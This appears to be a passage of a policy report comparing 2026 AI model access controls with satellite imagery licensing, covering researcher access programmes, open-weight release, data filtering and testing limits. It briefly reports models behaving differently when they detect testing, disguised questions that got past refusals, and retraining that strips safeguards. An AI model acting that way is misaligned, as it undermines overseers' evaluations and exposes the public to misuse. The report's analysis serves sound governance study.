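Researchers who study AI models have different needs from those who use them as tools. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 paper by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, argued that many studies require more than sending a model questions and reading its answers. Researchers may need to see the model's probability for each possible next word, train it further or examine its internal calculations. The paper proposed a special research service that would allow more of this without giving them the model's weights.

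The programmes of 2026 mostly help scientists use models. Anthropic offers a plan to heads of laboratories at universities and nonprofit research institutions, who can add their staff. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic still kept biologists and chemists on its less capable Opus models, because Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, through which these scientists can apply to use Mythos.

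OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI selects them partly on their biosafety and security controls. The company admits that its standard safeguards cause considerable trouble for some researchers doing useful work.

Judging applicants by their institution makes them easier to check, because a university has laboratories, safety officers and a reputation to lose. But it shares a weakness with India's old rules on satellite images, which favoured applicants with official contacts. A capable scientist who is between jobs, or at a small institute in a poor country, may have an equally good purpose but nobody to vouch for them.

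Safety researchers can make some use of the security programmes. An independent researcher can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier and, if accepted, test whether the model will help with tasks that the public version blocks. But the tier loosens only the cyber safeguards, and the usual rules on forbidden uses still apply. Studying how a model reaches its answers requires access to its internals, which anyone can get with an open-weight model. However, results from an open-weight model may not hold for the strongest closed models, which regulators most want to understand.

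### Comparing the rules

NOAA has a law that specifies whom it should license and lets it write public rules. AI has no equivalent law, and the bills in Congress that would create one have not passed. The government has instead relied on requests and on export law, neither of which required it to publish criteria beforehand. Companies can write detailed rules for their own customers, as Anthropic has, but they can change them at any time.

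If courts treat a model's answers as speech, a new licensing law will probably need clear criteria, fast decisions and a route to a judge. The tiered satellite licensing system already has most of these for ordinary licensing decisions, but not for shutter control orders. Without waiting for Congress, an AI company could have someone outside its vetting team review refusals, and it could publish how many are overturned.

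| Arrangement | Legal basis | Written criteria | Time limit | Appeal | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's managed access | company policy, at the government's request | two broad grounds for release | none until the war ended | none known | the policy, through customers, but not individual decisions |
| 2020 satellite licence tiers | federal law and regulations | published definitions and thresholds | 60 days to decide; temporary conditions normally end within three years | yes, within the Commerce Department | rules, thresholds and number of licences |
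| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | contract with the customer | detailed for the lower tiers, case by case at the top | two-day and two-week targets, none at the top | none, but applicants can try again after seven days | rules, but no figures found on refusals |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | contract with the customer | general factors | none found | none found | how to apply and the main conditions |
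| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | export law | none published beforehand | lifted after 19 days | none known | the action, but little of the evidence |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | government request | none published | described only as initial | none known | OpenAI's confirmation, after leaks |
| Voluntary framework for frontier models | executive order | not public | up to 30 days' early access | none known | the order, but not the details |

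## Where images and models differ

The limits on AI models in 2026 share several features with satellite policy, including voluntary requests and unpublished rules. But an image records one place at one time, while people can find new uses for a model for years, so some of the satellite lessons apply more strongly to AI and others hardly apply.

### A model's abilities last

Delaying the release of satellite images by two weeks can protect troops, because they may have moved by then. But a model that can find flaws in a power company's software can still find them six months later, unless someone has fixed them.

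In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is short because a given ability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce. A task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She still supports delaying open releases and improving forecasts of dangerous abilities, because both give defenders more time.

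Delay is therefore a weaker tool for models than for images. NOAA's temporary conditions on new satellites are a better guide than Planet's two-week wait because they gave agencies time to protect themselves. A developer could tie a model's wider release to progress on repairs and set a final release date for when open-weight rivals are likely to catch up.

There are exceptions for both images and models. A picture of a runway stays useful to a missile planner for years, and a model's knowledge of a particular software flaw is worthless once everyone has installed the patch.

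### Nobody can recall published weights

A satellite company cannot take back a picture it has sold. OECD (2026) points out that open trade in satellite data reduces control over who uses the data. But the company keeps the satellite and can refuse to supply the next picture. A developer that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, gives away the means of producing every later answer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

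Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider a significant barrier to casual misuse (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), but determined users can still find a copy that someone has kept or reposted. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. Many of these models are small, so the count shows how common the practice is but is weak evidence of how much harm it does.

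DigitalGlobe's blurring was harder to undo than most AI safeguards, because a customer who bought a half-metre image could not recover the detail the company had removed. Safety training often leaves a model's underlying ability in place. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make undoing them take more work.

The nearest equivalent to blurring is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. According to Bengio and colleagues, such filtering can make a model ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as defences added later.

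Filtering has limits too. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for some narrower topics, and that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be unsuitable for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user supplies.

These differences strengthen the case for starting with restricted access. Officials could have tightened a resolution limit for future images if loosening it had turned out badly, but a developer can't take back model weights once it has published them. Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose staff helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, gradually widened access to its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and the company published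 the weights last.

The framework also recommends judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded user could make from it. OpenAI did something similar before publishing gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues report that the company retrained the model for harmful purposes and found that the retrained version still fell short of its own "high" risk threshold.

### A model can do some of the attacker's work

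An image can show a commander where aircraft are parked, but the commander still needs missiles, a crew and a plan to attack them. Interpreting the image also takes skill. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls analysis the satellite industry's biggest technical challenge apart from capturing the images. AI tools are making analysis easier, so old evidence about the harm from images may understate the danger today.

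A model can also carry out part of an attack, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the AI Security Institute's tests. The Mumbai gunmen probably gained little from satellite images because they already had training, weapons and a scout. Their case is less reassuring about hacking, because one model might supply several of the things an attacker lacks.

The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. The 2025 laboratory experiment with novices is consistent with this.

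A satellite company usually can't see how a customer uses an image after delivery, so Germany's test has to rely on facts known before the sale. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use as it happens. A request to test one login page may look harmless, but a long series of requests may reveal a break-in while there is still time to stop it. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring customers after the initial check, which they can't do when customers run published weights on their own computers.

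### No single number measures the danger

An engineer can calculate a satellite's resolution from its camera and orbit, and the resolution changes little after launch. A model's danger has several parts. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological misuse. It measured what each model knew, how well the service blocked harmful requests, and how harmful the answers were when requests got through. Knowledge rose in every model family. Blocking improved in only some families, and the severity of harmful answers changed little.

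A model's test result also depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models tested, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A satellite customer can't get a similar sevenfold gain, from half-metre to 7 cm detail, by paying for more processing of the same image.

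More spending does not improve results on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains were largest on tasks where a model could check its own results, such as writing computer code, and those tasks also raise the most worry about misuse.

Better supporting software can also raise an existing model's score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote software to guide weaker ones through a set of tasks. With the best of this software, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 48.8 to 85.5 per cent without retraining. A model that started at 76.1 per cent gained much less. Someone who tested GPT-5.4-mini on its own would have badly underestimated what users could later do with it.

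Some of a model's abilities become known only after its release. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers discovered after one system became public that it answered forbidden questions about explosives if users disguised the questions. The paper concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

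Tests can also become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks in one of the AI Security Institute's hacking test suites, so the suite could no longer measure how capable they were.

Classifying models by purpose would not solve the problem. A radar satellite's type is fixed, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a general-purpose model that happens to be "strikingly capable" at computer security.

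A fixed threshold like the half-metre limit is therefore less suitable for AI, and regular review matters even more than it did for images of Israel. Reviews also have to be able to tighten limits as well as loosen them. NOAA cannot tighten its tiers on its own initiative. An AI regulator with the same restriction could not respond if someone found a dangerous ability in a hosted model a month after its approval. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer changes the training, the tools or the form of release.

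### Copies of a model are hard to count

Governments can keep track of satellites because each one needs a launch and a ground station, and other countries can follow it from the ground. Someone running a model on a private computer leaves no such trace. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models with more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Nobody can work out the number of users from the download count, because one person or automated system may download the same file many times.

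The final user may also receive a version of the model that other people have altered more than once since the original developer released it. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models altered at least twice.

This weakens the case for licensing everyone who supplies a model, but not the case for licensing the companies that train the strongest ones. Those companies need large data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a satellite ground station. Toner similarly argues that export controls on chips can limit who builds the largest computing clusters but cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

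Hosting sites fall between the two. Tse and colleagues suggest that the sites could check users' identities once the developer no longer controls access. These checks would cover only the first download, and Germany's satellite law has the same gap.

### The worst case is much worse

A satellite image might help an army hit a base and kill dozens of people, while a model that helped someone start a pandemic could contribute to millions of deaths. That is not the most likely outcome, but in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

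The difference in scale affects what people can conclude from a good record. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has the same independent chance *p* of happening each year. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5 per cent.

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly chance not rejected | Expected deaths a year at that chance, if a disaster kills 100 | If a disaster kills 1 million |
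|---|---|---|---|
| 27, as since the launch of Ikonos | 10.5% | about 11 | about 105,000 |
| 4, as since the launch of ChatGPT | 53% | about 53 | about 530,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true chances may be tiny. But 27 years without a disaster is fairly reassuring about the risk of one that would kill 100 people, and very weak evidence about the risk of one that would kill a million. The record for AI is weaker still, because models were much less capable for most of those four years.

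The fact that satellite images have caused little harm should therefore carry little weight in decisions about the most dangerous AI abilities. It makes sense to impose some limits before there is proof of harm, as NOAA did with new kinds of satellite. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

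A terrible worst case does not show that a particular restriction will help. Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for rules that act on predicted harm, burden people who have done nothing wrong or bypass ordinary lawmaking. They would rather spend money on screening DNA orders and securing hospitals, schools and power grids. They warn that if a country relies mainly on restricting models, one discovery that makes training cheaper could remove its protection.

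Their strongest example is software that finds flaws automatically, which has been freely available for years and which defenders have used well. But the thousands of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing suggest that defenders now find flaws faster than they can fix them. Funding defence and briefly delaying access therefore work better together than either does alone.

### Landsat had a public owner

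The US government could give Landsat images away because it owned them. Companies own Claude and GPT, so a government that wanted to offer the public free access to such a model would have to fund its own, pay a company for access or force a company to provide it.

Cost alone would not rule out a public model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, comparable to the expected cost of Landsat 7. But a Landsat image from 1999 is still useful for studying forests, while a frontier model may be outdated within a year. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep paying for new models.

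The Landsat lesson about free access therefore applies less strongly to AI. The experience of Space Imaging, DigitalGlobe and Planet is more relevant because, as with AI, private companies own the product and the government is an important customer. A public agency could still buy hosted access for researchers who cannot afford it. This would copy Landsat's benefits more closely than asking companies to give models away.

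Open weights protect honest users from losing access in a way that a free hosted service does not. A university that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes its prices or stops publishing weights. The same permanence makes a dangerous release hard to correct.

### Do other precedents fit better?

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for the worst case. They depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain and possible to track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and publishing model weights has no direct nuclear counterpart.

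Encryption is a better analogy than satellite imagery for the copying and concealment of AI models. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released it. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually loosened the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. But encryption mainly protects information, so we can learn little from its success about a tool that can also carry out attacks.

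Controls on biological data make sense because nobody can withdraw a dangerous virus's genome once it is published, and the worst-case harm from its misuse is severe. Even after publication, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce the virus's DNA, which gives society a second chance to stop an attack, whereas hacking usually has no such physical step.

Satellites remain the closest match for the market, because none of the other three has so many competing private suppliers.

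### The case against the comparison

The best argument against the comparison is that its errors all make releasing a model look safer than it is. Mistakes in satellite policy were usually limited and often correctable. If a regulator allowed overly sharp images, it could change the rule for later ones, and the old images would slowly lose their military value. Officials who learn from that experience will tend to favour openness and wait for evidence of harm. With a dangerous open-weight model, that evidence might appear only after millions of downloads, and nobody could undo the release.

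The history of satellite imagery policy also happened only once, so nobody can test how it would have gone under different rules. Hatz notes that researchers who study nuclear policy face the same problem.

This argument is convincing about how much access to allow, but much less so about how governments behave when they restrict it. Hatz found that nuclear history can provide useful warnings even where the technologies differ greatly, and the warnings from satellite policy mostly concern institutions. The outdated 2 m limit on images of Israel and the informal request to Planet resulted from government behavior, not from imaging technology.

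AI already has similar cases in the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished testing framework. Lawfare notes that governments now see commercial satellite images as a strategic asset. They see frontier models the same way, which helps explain why officials use the same informal methods for both.

The institutional lessons can improve how officials set a limit, but they cannot show how strict it should be. A fair office with published criteria could still approve a disastrous release. Even a good procedure may need changing for AI. An automatic end date works well for limits on images, but if a ban on publishing a model's weights ended by default, one missed deadline could allow a release that can't be undone. Officials should have to decide at each deadline whether to keep the ban, and publish their reasons.
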